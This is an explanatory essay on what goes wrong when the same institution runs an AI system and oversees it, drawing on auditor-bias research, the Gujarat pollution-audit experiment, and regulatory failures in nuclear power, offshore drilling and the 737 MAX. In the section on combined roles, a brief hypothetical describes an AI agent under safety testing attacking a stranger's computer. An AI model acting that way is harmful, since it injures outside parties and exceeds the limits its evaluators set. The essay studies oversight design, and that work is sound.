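# When the Overseer and the Operator of an AI System Are the Same Institution

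## What does it mean for an institution to oversee its own AI?

Many institutions that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) also decide whether it is safe and lawful. In 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave its officers Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people in the street from their faces. ICE's sister agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), developed the app. Privacy officers at both agencies agreed that such a tool requires a privacy impact assessment but then found that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient", according to a protest letter from the privacy advocacy group EPIC (2025) and two dozen allied organisations.

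EPIC thinks the officers got it wrong. Even if they were right, an outsider would have trouble knowing that, because the officers worked for the agencies that wanted the app. The same difficulty arises when an AI company clears its own model for release or when a regulator adopts the kind of system it regulates.

### Operators, overseers and six jobs

The operator is the institution that builds, runs or uses an AI system and gains from its use. The overseer is whoever judges whether the system meets safety, privacy or legal requirements and can demand changes. "Combined roles" means the operator and overseer belong to the same institution or answer to the same head.

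The words about the same head matter because large institutions have layers. According to the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) inventory of AI uses, CBP owns and operates the models that match faces for Mobile Fortify, and ICE officers see the results. In European legal terms, CBP would be the provider (the maker) and ICE the deployer (the user). A review by privacy officers from both agencies is a weak outside check, since both agencies answer to the same secretary.

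"Oversight" is also a loose word. It covers at least six jobs:

- Setting the standard: writing down what the system must achieve and what it must never do.
- Testing: measuring the system against that standard.
- Certifying: deciding, on the evidence, that the system may go into use.
- Monitoring: watching how the system behaves once people depend on it.
- Investigating incidents: finding out what went wrong and why.
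- Ordering a stop: taking the system out of use, or forbidding a particular use of it.

An institution may do some of these jobs itself and leave others to outsiders. In American face recognition, for instance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, does the testing. It measures error rates across the industry, and EPIC's letter cites its figures to argue that the technology fails more often on women and people of colour. The agency that wants to use face recognition then handles certification itself, deciding whether errors of that size are tolerable on the street.

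Self-oversight is usually a matter of degree, depending on which oversight jobs the institution keeps. If it tests its own system against a standard that someone else wrote, and publishes the results, outsiders have something to check. If it also writes the standard, it can pass almost any system by lowering that standard. And if nobody else can order it to stop, the institution has to act against its own interest when it has the most to lose by stopping.

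### Who checks, and where they sit

Standards bodies classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the system being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the institution checks its own system, as when a developer attacks its own model to find weaknesses. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest in the system but did not make it. For example, a bank may test a vendor's credit-scoring model before buying it. The bank wants to find the faults because it will have to deal with them, but it also wants a product it can use. A third-party assessment comes from a body independent of both the maker and the customer. In the European Union, this may be a notified body, an organisation that public authorities have designated to check products against legal requirements before they go into use.

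A third party doesn't need official standing to assess an AI system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, whose audit revealed that COMPAS, a program the US justice system uses to predict reoffending, was biased against defendants of colour. ProPublica was an assessor but not an overseer in the sense used here, because it could publish its findings but couldn't make a court change anything.

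Verma and her... 

[Correction: the unfinished line just above is a slip and should be deleted.]

According to Verma and colleagues, assessments by an organisation's own staff catch faults before launch, while they are still cheap to fix, whereas an outside audit after launch may come too late to prevent harm. Yet outsiders seldom find these internal assessments credible, partly because organisations carry them out in different ways and rarely share the results. The assessments may still be accurate, since both reasons concern only what outsiders can see.

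An assessor is independent in fact if the interests of the institution under assessment do not influence the assessor's judgement, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect that they do. English courts have long treated a lack of apparent independence as enough to disqualify a judge. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords disqualified the Lord Chancellor from a canal company's dispute because he owned shares in the company, although nobody suggested that the shares had swayed him.

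An overseer that is formally separate from an institution may also still not be independent of it. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, cites evidence that US presidents typically control policy at formally independent agencies by the end of their first term, in part by appointing people whose preferences they can predict.

Institutions can separate the roles of operator and overseer in two broad ways. Under functional separation, both stay in one institution but have different staff, reporting lines and access to information. Under structural separation, they sit in different institutions with different heads and budgets. A US inspector general, who works inside a department but also reports to Congress, is a strong version of functional separation. Kimery (2026), in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID*, reports that the inspector general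 of Homeland Security found that a vendor for the department's TSA checkpoints could extract images of travellers' passports and driving licences without the agency's knowledge. An overseer in the same institution as the operator can evidently produce an embarrassing finding, at least when it has its own staff and reports to someone outside.

### Five forms of combined roles

In the case of Mobile Fortify, the agency that uses the tool also certifies its use. Approval extends the agency's operational reach, so the agency benefits even if no money changes hands. The privacy officers may care a good deal about privacy, but they have the same employer as the people waiting for the tool.

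A developer that evaluates its own model has a financial interest in the result, because its revenue depends on whether it releases the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test new models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide whether to release them. The best argument for this arrangement is that nobody else knows the models as well.

A regulator may use AI that it is also responsible for supervising. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises AI in the EU's own institutions. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, its head, Wiewiórowski (2026), told members of the European Parliament that the EDPS is one of those institutions and has to obey the same rules. There is no commercial motive here, but if the EDPS's own AI causes a problem, the obvious authority to report it to is the EDPS itself.

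A government body may both promote AI and regulate it. The EDPS is also a mild example of this, since it runs a pilot "sandbox" to help EU institutions make AI systems comply with the law, with what Wiewiórowski calls "a strong focus on fostering innovation". A ministry ordered to both grow and restrain a national AI industry would be a stronger example. A promoter need not operate any AI system, but it belongs on the list because it benefits when the systems it judges succeed.

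The last form, which is easy to overlook, is an evaluator whose own test causes harm. Suppose a safety institute gives an AI agent internet access to see whether it will attack other computers, and the agent attacks a stranger's computer. The institute was running the system during the test, so it had become an operator. Its staff now know more than anyone else about what happened, but they also chose the limits that failed.

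### Nobody should judge their own cause

People have long distrusted arrangements like these. Roman law contained the rule that nobody should judge their own case, which lawyers still cite in Latin as *nemo iudex in sua causa*. The leading English precedent is *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610). The College of Physicians had imprisoned a physician for practising without its licence, and Chief Justice Edward Coke held that the College could not be judge, minister and party at the same time.

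Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons why no one should judge their own case. First, people act for their own benefit, so someone with a stake in a dispute will probably judge it badly. Second, even if that person would judge it perfectly, fairness would entitle the other side to be judge as well. The concern about accuracy applies to AI with little change. The concern about fairness applies differently, because the person whose face an officer scans was never a party to the approval and had no claim to be a judge of it.

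The rule's scope is disputed. Vermeule places at its core the judge who is also a named party to the case. Further out are judges with a financial interest, then judges whose friends or relatives have one, then judges whose ruling would enlarge the power of their own institution. A company that clears its own model is fairly close to the core because it has a direct financial interest. A privacy officer on a government salary is much further out, with only a small stake in the agency's ambitions.

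American law does not apply the rule strictly to government agencies. The leading decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), concerned a Wisconsin board of practising physicians that could investigate a doctor, bring charges and then suspend the doctor's licence. The board investigated Duane Larkin, who performed abortions in Milwaukee, and called a hearing on whether he had practised under another name, let an unlicensed physician work at his clinic and split fees. A lower court blocked the hearing, reasoning that the board could not rule on charges it had investigated itself.

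The justices reversed unanimously. They presumed that officials who judge cases are honest, and required a challenger to show that combining investigation with judgement poses an intolerable risk of bias under "a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness". They pointed out that judges issue arrest warrants and then preside over the trials. The combination does not, "without more", violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The additional factor could be a financial interest in the outcome, or special facts that make the risk too high. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes this as the accepted view of federal agencies for decades afterwards.

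Vermeule goes further and calls the maxim a misleading half-truth. He argues that pointing to a conflict of interest never settles how to design an institution. The design also depends on whether an impartial judge is available and what the drawbacks of using one would be. One drawback can be expense, which is why local tennis tournaments let players call their own lines in the early rounds. Another can be a loss of expertise, since those with a stake in a decision have the most reason to learn about it. Other protections may also substitute for a separate judge. The framers of the US Constitution let each house of Congress expel its own members but required a two-thirds vote to guard against abuse.

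This seems right as far as it goes, and it means that anyone who defends combined roles in AI has to say which other protections are in place and show that they work.

*Withrow* gives such a defender less help than one might expect. The Wisconsin board was judging someone else, while an institution that clears its own AI is judging its own work. The U.S. Supreme Court expressly set that situation aside, noting that letting a decision-maker review "his own prior decisions raises problems that are not present here". The privacy officers in the Mobile Fortify case came close to this when they relied on a 2019 assessment of an older ICE database. Larkin also had a lawyer, who sat through the investigation and could have fought the charges at the hearing. When an agency or a company approves its own system, usually nobody has the job of arguing the other side. Finally, due process binds the state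 when it takes away someone's liberty or property, so it has no bearing on whether a private company may release a model based on its own tests.

The case also gives an example of functional separation. After the lower court's ruling, the Wisconsin board began assigning each new case to one member to investigate, while the other members, who would judge it, stayed out of the investigation. Federal law similarly bars agency employees who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it. But the statute exempts the heads of the agency, who may direct an investigation and then rule on the result.

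## Why does checking one's own institution go wrong?

Rules that separate investigators from judges, like the one the Wisconsin board adopted, rest on the suspicion that an assessor with a stake in the answer will judge badly. Economists and psychologists have measured how much such a stake distorts judgment, mostly by studying accountants, pollution auditors and factory inspectors. Most of these assessors worked for separate firms that the assessed company hired and paid. They were formally more independent than a privacy officer or safety tester who reviews an employer's own system.

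Four things can distort an institution's assessment of itself: the assessor's incentives, the assessor's unnoticed bias, the operator's control of information, and a focus on easily measured goals at the expense of others.

### Incentives

Suppose a safety reviewer at an AI company has doubts about a model due for release on Monday. If she objects, the release slips, and within a week everyone can see the lost sales, the idle marketing team, and the manager who has to explain the new date. That manager may also set her pay and decide on her promotion. If she approves the model and it does harm, the harm will probably come months later and fall mostly on people outside the company, and people may never trace it to her decision.

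*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes an American system in which company managers chose the outside auditors who were supposed to check them. Companies were more likely to change auditors after a critical report. A large accounting firm can survive losing a client, but the career of the partner responsible for that client may stall. Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that the power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse.

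An internal watchdog doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron, the energy company whose collapse led to Andersen's own.

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates these incentives. An assessor gains b by approving a system that ought to fail, but loses L if somebody finds out, which happens with probability q. The expected loss is qL, so false approval benefits the assessor on average when b is greater than qL. If b = 2 and L = 10, that is true whenever q is below 20%. The expected loss is 1 when q is 10%, which is less than the gain of 2, and 3 when q is 30%, which is more.

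Reforms can change any of the three quantities:

| Reform | What it changes | Effect, starting from b = 2 and L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the operator chooses and pays the assessor | b falls, say to 1 | The threshold drops to 10% |
| A second assessor repeats a sample of the checks | q rises | False approval stops paying once q passes 20% |
| An assessor caught lying loses a licence or a well-paid job | L rises, say to 20 | The threshold drops to 10% |

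The chance of getting caught, q, is the chance that somebody rechecks the case multiplied by the chance that a recheck would expose the false approval. If inspectors recheck 40% of cases but would recognise only half of the false approvals among them, q is 20%.

An institution that checks itself can easily get all three quantities wrong. It controls b, because it sets the reviewer's pay and prospects. q may be close to zero if no outsider repeats the tests. And L will be small if the institution has no wish to punish an approval it wanted.

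### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of this reasoning comes from an experiment in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The auditors were to visit in three seasons, measure pollution and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plants chose and paid their auditors, although the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row.

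*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants under this system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

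- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
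- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers sent back-checkers to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might be checked. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and had placed 73% in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checkers found 59% of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

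Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they also reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still put 39% of their smoke readings in the band just below the limit, while back-checkers found only 14% of readings there.

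About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator was much more likely to threaten them with closure or cut off their utilities. It did so in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly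 over.

In the model's terms, random assignment and the central pool reduced b, since a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor. Back-checks raised q. The higher fee and the accuracy bonus raised L by giving auditors more to lose. But the experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't separate their effects. The bonus may have helped, because the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when it began. However, it began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so something else that changed that year could explain the jump.

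The researchers also doubt that the parts of the package would work alone. Even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business if plants could choose them. Auditors could also take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked their readings. By a very rough estimate, the whole package cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

### Bias that the assessor does not notice

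An auditor may knowingly invent a pollution reading, but Moore and colleagues argue in their 2006 article that such deliberate corruption is the exception among professionals and that unconscious bias does more damage. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more harshly, yet sincerely believe they have been fair.

The accounting profession disagreed. According to *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* in MIT Sloan Management Review, the profession's American institute acknowledged the pressure on auditors but held that they could be independent enough for people to rely on their work. In 2000 one of its representatives told the US securities regulator, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." He may well have meant it, but if the bias is unconscious, a biased auditor would say the same thing.

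The article also describes how an honest professional might end up taking part in a fraud. In the first year, an auditor approves an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. In the second, the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's approval was a mistake. In the third, the auditor accepts a clear violation and hopes that the client will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are covering up the violation together. This is a hypothesis about cases like Enron, and the article doesn't test it directly. An in-house reviewer who approved last year's version of an AI system and now has doubts about this year's is in a similar position.

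In an experiment reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five cases that the accounting rules did not settle. Half the auditors read that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and half that they were working for a potential investor in it. Those told they worked for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they worked for the investor.

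That difference is real, though not huge. When the auditors gave their own valuations, the gap was in the same direction but not statistically significant. But the experimenters gave participants little reason to be biased, since the client was imaginary and no money was at stake. The auditors had also recently come from Arthur Andersen and had just signed a consent form with the words "independence and bias" in its title, so they were probably on guard against bias.

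A second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a company, each with an adviser. After advising their clients, the advisers privately wrote down their own estimates of the company's value. They earned a bonus if they came close to $14 million, the value a panel of professors had settled on. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Advisers on a flat fee, who gained nothing by favouring their clients, were also biased, and the type of pay made no significant difference.

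The advisers realised that their role had affected their valuations, but they badly underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million.

This is a problem for the model, which assumes that an assessor knows when an approval is false. Raising L deters lying but does much less to prevent errors that people don't know they are making. Disclosing the conflict of interest may not help either, because some advisers seem to feel freer to give slanted advice once they have warned the client. The 2006 article therefore recommends changing the relationship between auditor and client: auditors should sell no other services to the companies they audit, take no jobs with them, serve for a fixed term during which the client can't dismiss them, and then hand over to a different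 firm.

A critic named Nelson replied that reformers should trust the auditing profession and collect more data before acting. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) answered in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk.

Bias is stubborn, but better incentives worked well in Gujarat, probably because a pollution reading leaves little room for interpretation. An auditor who sends a sample to a laboratory gets a number, and would have to decide to report a different one. The accounting cases had no clear answer, so a preference could affect judgment unnoticed. Random assignment may also have weakened the auditors' attachment to their clients. And the experimental reward for accuracy was only a few dollars.

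### What factory inspectors report

Many international brands pay auditing firms to check whether their suppliers use child labour, underpay workers or block fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses one large firm's records of 16,795 audits, covering 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit listed 6.5 violations.

Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. They reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. This second difference may arise because auditors become more lenient with factories they know, although a returning auditor may also just look at the same things as last time.

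These are observational data, so some hidden difference between the audits could be responsible. Short and colleagues reduced that risk by comparing audits of the same factory and accounting for the fact that violations tend to fall from one audit to the next. They also learned in interviews that the firm picked its teams mostly by language and availability. But they had no back-checks, so they couldn't compare the violations auditors recorded with the actual number.

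The effects are much smaller than in Gujarat. One likely reason is that all these auditors worked for the same firm and management, whoever paid for a particular audit. The Gujarat reform changed nearly everything about an auditor's situation at once and started from a system where false reports were routine.

### Who controls the information

Even an unbiased assessor with no stake in the result can judge only what they can see. In Gujarat, auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls for the day. Auditors who inspect factories for child labour have to learn to detect it even when no children are present.

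The operator has an even greater advantage when the thing under inspection is an AI model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that most outside assessments use only public information and public products. An outsider usually can't tell exactly how a company ran its tests or whether it softened or withheld bad results. When companies do grant deeper access, they can heavily influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. (Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI, and would benefit if there were more auditing. Their description of the access problem is plausible all the same.)

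An in-house overseer may have the same problem. The team that builds the system decides which tests to run, which logs to keep and which results go into the summary that the overseer reads. Sometimes the information doesn't exist. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as optional and a waste of time. If nobody recorded where the training data came from, even a fully independent reviewer can't check it. In the model, this lowers q even if nobody lies.

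### Goals that are easy to measure

A company can count the days until a release and the tests a model has passed more easily than the accidents a careful review prevented. If it rewards its staff for what is easy to count, they will sensibly spend their time on that. An overseer who answers to the same boss as the staff will usually work towards the same targets.

This mechanism has less direct evidence than the others. The Gujarat auditors habitually reported readings just below the limit, which shows how a single number can attract everyone's attention. But they were faking results, which is different from neglecting whatever the number leaves out.

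When Short and colleagues counted violations in their factory study, they left out the right to organise and bargain collectively, among other things, because auditors applied those standards differently from place to place. This was sensible for a statistical study, but a brand that ranked its suppliers by the same count would ignore whether workers can form a union.

The same could happen in AI. A company can score a model on how often it refuses a fixed list of dangerous requests. It is much harder to measure whether the model makes some of its users dependent on it, so the company may put that off. Brundage and colleagues worry that outside AI audits could also turn into a "checkbox exercise", so moving the overseer to another institution is not enough to solve the problem.

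### The case for combined roles

There is also a strong case for letting an institution check its own AI system, and it starts with knowledge. The people who built the system remember the shortcuts they took and can tell a dangerous result from a broken test. Even Moore and colleagues, in the 2006 article, accept that expertise and vested interests often go together.

Insiders can also look at training data, failed experiments and internal complaints, while outsiders mostly rely on what the company has published. The company can't safely close this gap by publishing everything, because some of that material would help thieves and attackers.

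Verma and colleagues also count speed in favour of internal assessments. Suppose an internal reviewer notices in March that a hiring model marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. Her colleagues can change the training data in April. An outside auditor who arrives after the September launch can report the problem, but by then the model has been rejecting people for weeks, and the auditor has no power to redesign it.

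The factory data support the claim that competence matters. Audit teams reported about 0.14 more violations per audit for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken, and about 0.6 fewer when the supplier paid. Roughly four more courses therefore went with as large a difference as a change of payer. An independent assessor who doesn't know what to look for isn't much use. Keeping auditors independent can also mean losing knowledge, because auditors who must move on every few years take what they have learned about the client with them. Studies disagree about whether forcing companies to change audit firms makes audits better or worse.

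An institution's own reasons to be careful may not be enough to make it check itself well. A company that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits and lose customers, and the accounting profession made the same argument about its reputation. The 2006 article replies that these losses are distant and uncertain, while the harm from upsetting a client is immediate, and that people tend to risk a larger loss later to avoid a certain one now. The person who signs the approval may also have left by the time the lawsuit arrives.

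This defence addresses the control of information well, provided that the overseer can actually see what the builders see. It partly addresses the worry about measurable goals, since someone who knows a system well is more likely to notice what its test scores miss. It does not address incentives. Relying on insiders may also make unconscious bias worse, because the familiarity that makes them knowledgeable also attaches them to the project. The case for insiders is therefore much stronger for testing and monitoring a system than for deciding whether it may be used.

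### How far the evidence carries over to AI

None of these studies involved AI or tested an overseer judging an employer's own system, but the direction of the effects probably carries over. The psychological findings concern people making difficult judgements on behalf of someone with a known preference, which fairly describes an in-house AI reviewer's job. That reviewer also depends more on the operator than an outside auditor does on a client, because an auditor who loses one client usually has others.

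There is no reason to expect a similar reform to cut false approvals of AI systems by the same 80%. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, although they believe the underlying conflict of interest exists wherever the audited party hires the auditor.

Back-checks would be the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, a second inspector could use the same method as the first and compare the result with a legal limit. AI has few settled tools or measures of this kind, so two competent, honest assessors might disagree about a model. AI systems also change constantly, and according to Brundage and colleagues an audit can go out of date within days or weeks. Both problems make a second check less likely to expose a false approval. Some AI tests should still be easier to repeat than a pollution reading. If a company keeps a copy of the exact version it tested,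 a second assessor can run the same questions through it without a site visit.

Gujarat also had a regulator that wanted to know the truth. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports that the Pollution Control Board approved the reforms under study and took part in the research team. The Board could also cut off a plant's electricity. An agency or company that checks its own AI may have nobody above it who both wants to know the truth and can act on it.

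## What happened when public bodies checked activities they ran or promoted?

The pollution regulator in Gujarat had no stake in the factories it policed. Other public bodies have had to check an activity that they also ran, promoted or earned money from, and several failed so badly that long official inquiries followed. These inquiries are less rigorous than experiments, but they follow institutions over many years, and later events show how much separating the roles helped.

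### Nuclear power

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. It also owned laboratories and test reactors, and the division that developed new reactors controlled the budget for safety research.

A dispute over emergency cooling made public the trouble with having the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promote and regulate nuclear power. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, a backup system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the backup water escaped through the break without reaching the model core. The AEC responded with interim rules that let reactors keep running. At hearings that began in 1972, engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted those rules, and some described pressure from the reactor developers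 to keep quiet.

In 1974, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a separate energy research agency. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2012), a dissertation on regulators that also have other jobs, describes the split as a response to years of complaints that the AEC's safety programme was too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one.

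The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited most of its staff, and apparently some of its attitudes, from the Atomic Energy Commission. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety, and that the old promotional outlook still influenced it. A valve that stuck open played a central part in the accident. A valve had stuck open in the same way at an Ohio plant in 1977, without serious harm, but neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had properly warned other plants, even though the NRC was by then independent of the agency that promoted nuclear power.

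In 2001, Japan put its new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. NISA also promoted nuclear power itself. Two power companies later admitted that, on NISA's instructions, they had arranged for people to ask favourable questions at public meetings. Inspectors at a government body that supported NISA copied an inspection manual, including its mistakes, from the company whose fuel they were inspecting.

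In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, reported in July 2012 that the accident was "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. According to the commission, TEPCO and the nuclear safety regulator, NISA, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it but did not order it to act. The commission also found that NISA had learned how American plants were preparing, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for a total loss of power, but had not told Japanese operators.

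The commission also thought that NISA lacked the expertise to stand up to the companies. Moving an agency to another ministry doesn't give its engineers more expertise, and the commission warned that changing names and replacing people would not be enough.

In September 2012 Japan abolished NISA and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority under the environment ministry. In November 2024 the new authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was the first such refusal under the rules written after Fukushima, and NISA probably would not have made it. But the disaster also changed the rules and turned much of the public against nuclear power, so the new structure can't be the whole explanation.

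### Offshore drilling

The Interior Department set up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. MMS sold companies the right to drill in federal waters, collected the government's share of the proceeds and enforced safety rules on the same companies' rigs.

The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) lists some of the results. A consultant had reported six years earlier that the fail-safe device for stopping a blowout might not work in deep water, but the Minerals Management Service required no changes. The agency suppressed its own scientists' warnings about drilling in the Arctic. Employees routinely took gifts from oil companies. In one case that Interior's inspector general described in 2010, an inspector examined four of a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

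On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. The well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). Within about a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the Minerals Management Service because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". Revenue collection went to a separate office in 2010. A year later, leasing went to one new bureau and safety to another, but both still answered to the same assistant secretary.

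Salazar made his announcement while oil was still flowing and before any investigation had established what went wrong. The explanation was still popular, because an agency that profits from drilling has an obvious reason to go easy on drillers. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan 2017), the book that grew out of the dissertation, challenges that explanation.

Carrigan accepts that combining roles has drawbacks. In his dissertation, he compared a broad set of US federal agencies, using scores that the White House budget office gave to government programmes, and found that regulators with other major jobs were, on average, worse at reaching their goals. But he objects to concluding from this that splitting this regulator would have helped.

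One reason is that conflicting jobs may still need close coordination. Someone who decides where a company may drill should know which sites are dangerous, and safety engineers probably know this best. Putting the two groups in different agencies makes it harder to share that knowledge. Separating them within one agency reduces the conflict between them but also makes it somewhat harder for them to help each other.

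MMS already kept its revenue and offshore staff fairly separate. The revenue staff worked mainly from Colorado, while much of the offshore staff worked around the Gulf. This makes it less likely that revenue staff pressured safety inspectors, but it is little evidence about pressure from leasing, which the offshore side handled alongside safety.

Carrigan's other main reason is that an agency's priorities may reflect what politicians and the public want from it, whatever its internal structure. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post on a Middlebury College site, similarly argues that when MMS sped up the permits for BP's well in the Gulf, it was doing exactly what the region's members of Congress expected. If so, a separate safety agency would have faced the same members of Congress, who would also have voted on its budget.

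This is a strong objection to the idea that a split would have prevented the spill, but a weaker defence of the combined agency. A safety bureau with its own head can at least object in public when politicians press it to hurry, whereas a safety division has to persuade its director first. Carrigan treats the choice to combine roles as political, and politicians who want more drilling may prefer a combined agency because it allows drilling to expand with less public objection.

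The American government has partly reversed the reform. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order Secretary Doug Burgum signed on July 10, 2026, put leasing and safety back into a single bureau but left revenue collection outside it, expressly to avoid conflicts of interest. The department argues that the two bureaus duplicated each other's managers and computer systems, that coordinating them was a burden, and that the stricter drilling rules adopted since 2010 remain in force. It also says the root causes of Deepwater Horizon were mainly operational failures by companies, not how MMS was organised.

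That last claim is only partly convincing, because although the companies made the fatal mistakes, regulators exist to catch them. The presidential commission on the spill concluded in 2011 that the root causes were systemic and might recur without reform of both industry practice and government policy. It recommended an independent safety agency within the Interior Department.

Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, report that senior lawmakers fear the merger could weaken oversight. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports similar warnings from former investigators of the old system. Much depends on the new bureau's structure, which the department had not settled when it abolished the old separation. The order gives the bureau's director nine months to finalise that structure, including "clear internal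 lines of authority" for safety enforcement.

Patteson (2026), in *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*, reports that in August 2026 the bureau's acting director, Matt Giacona, was about to leave for the oilfield services company Halliburton. Halliburton had supplied the cement for the Deepwater Horizon well. Officials can move to the industry just as easily from a separate safety bureau, so the merger is not to blame for his move.

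### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 1996, Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) duty to promote air travel. The agency's difficulty with Boeing instead involved delegation. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, and since 2005 it has delegated this work to whole units inside companies. Boeing pays the members of its unit, but they are supposed to represent the FAA.

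The case for delegation is partly expertise and partly money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. New software on the plane, called MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta before the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way the following March. The two accidents killed 346 passengers and crew.

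The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing staff acting for the FAA had raised important issues inside Boeing but failed to keep the FAA adequately informed. An international panel of aviation regulators had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The delegation had left the FAA dependent on Boeing for the facts it needed for oversight.

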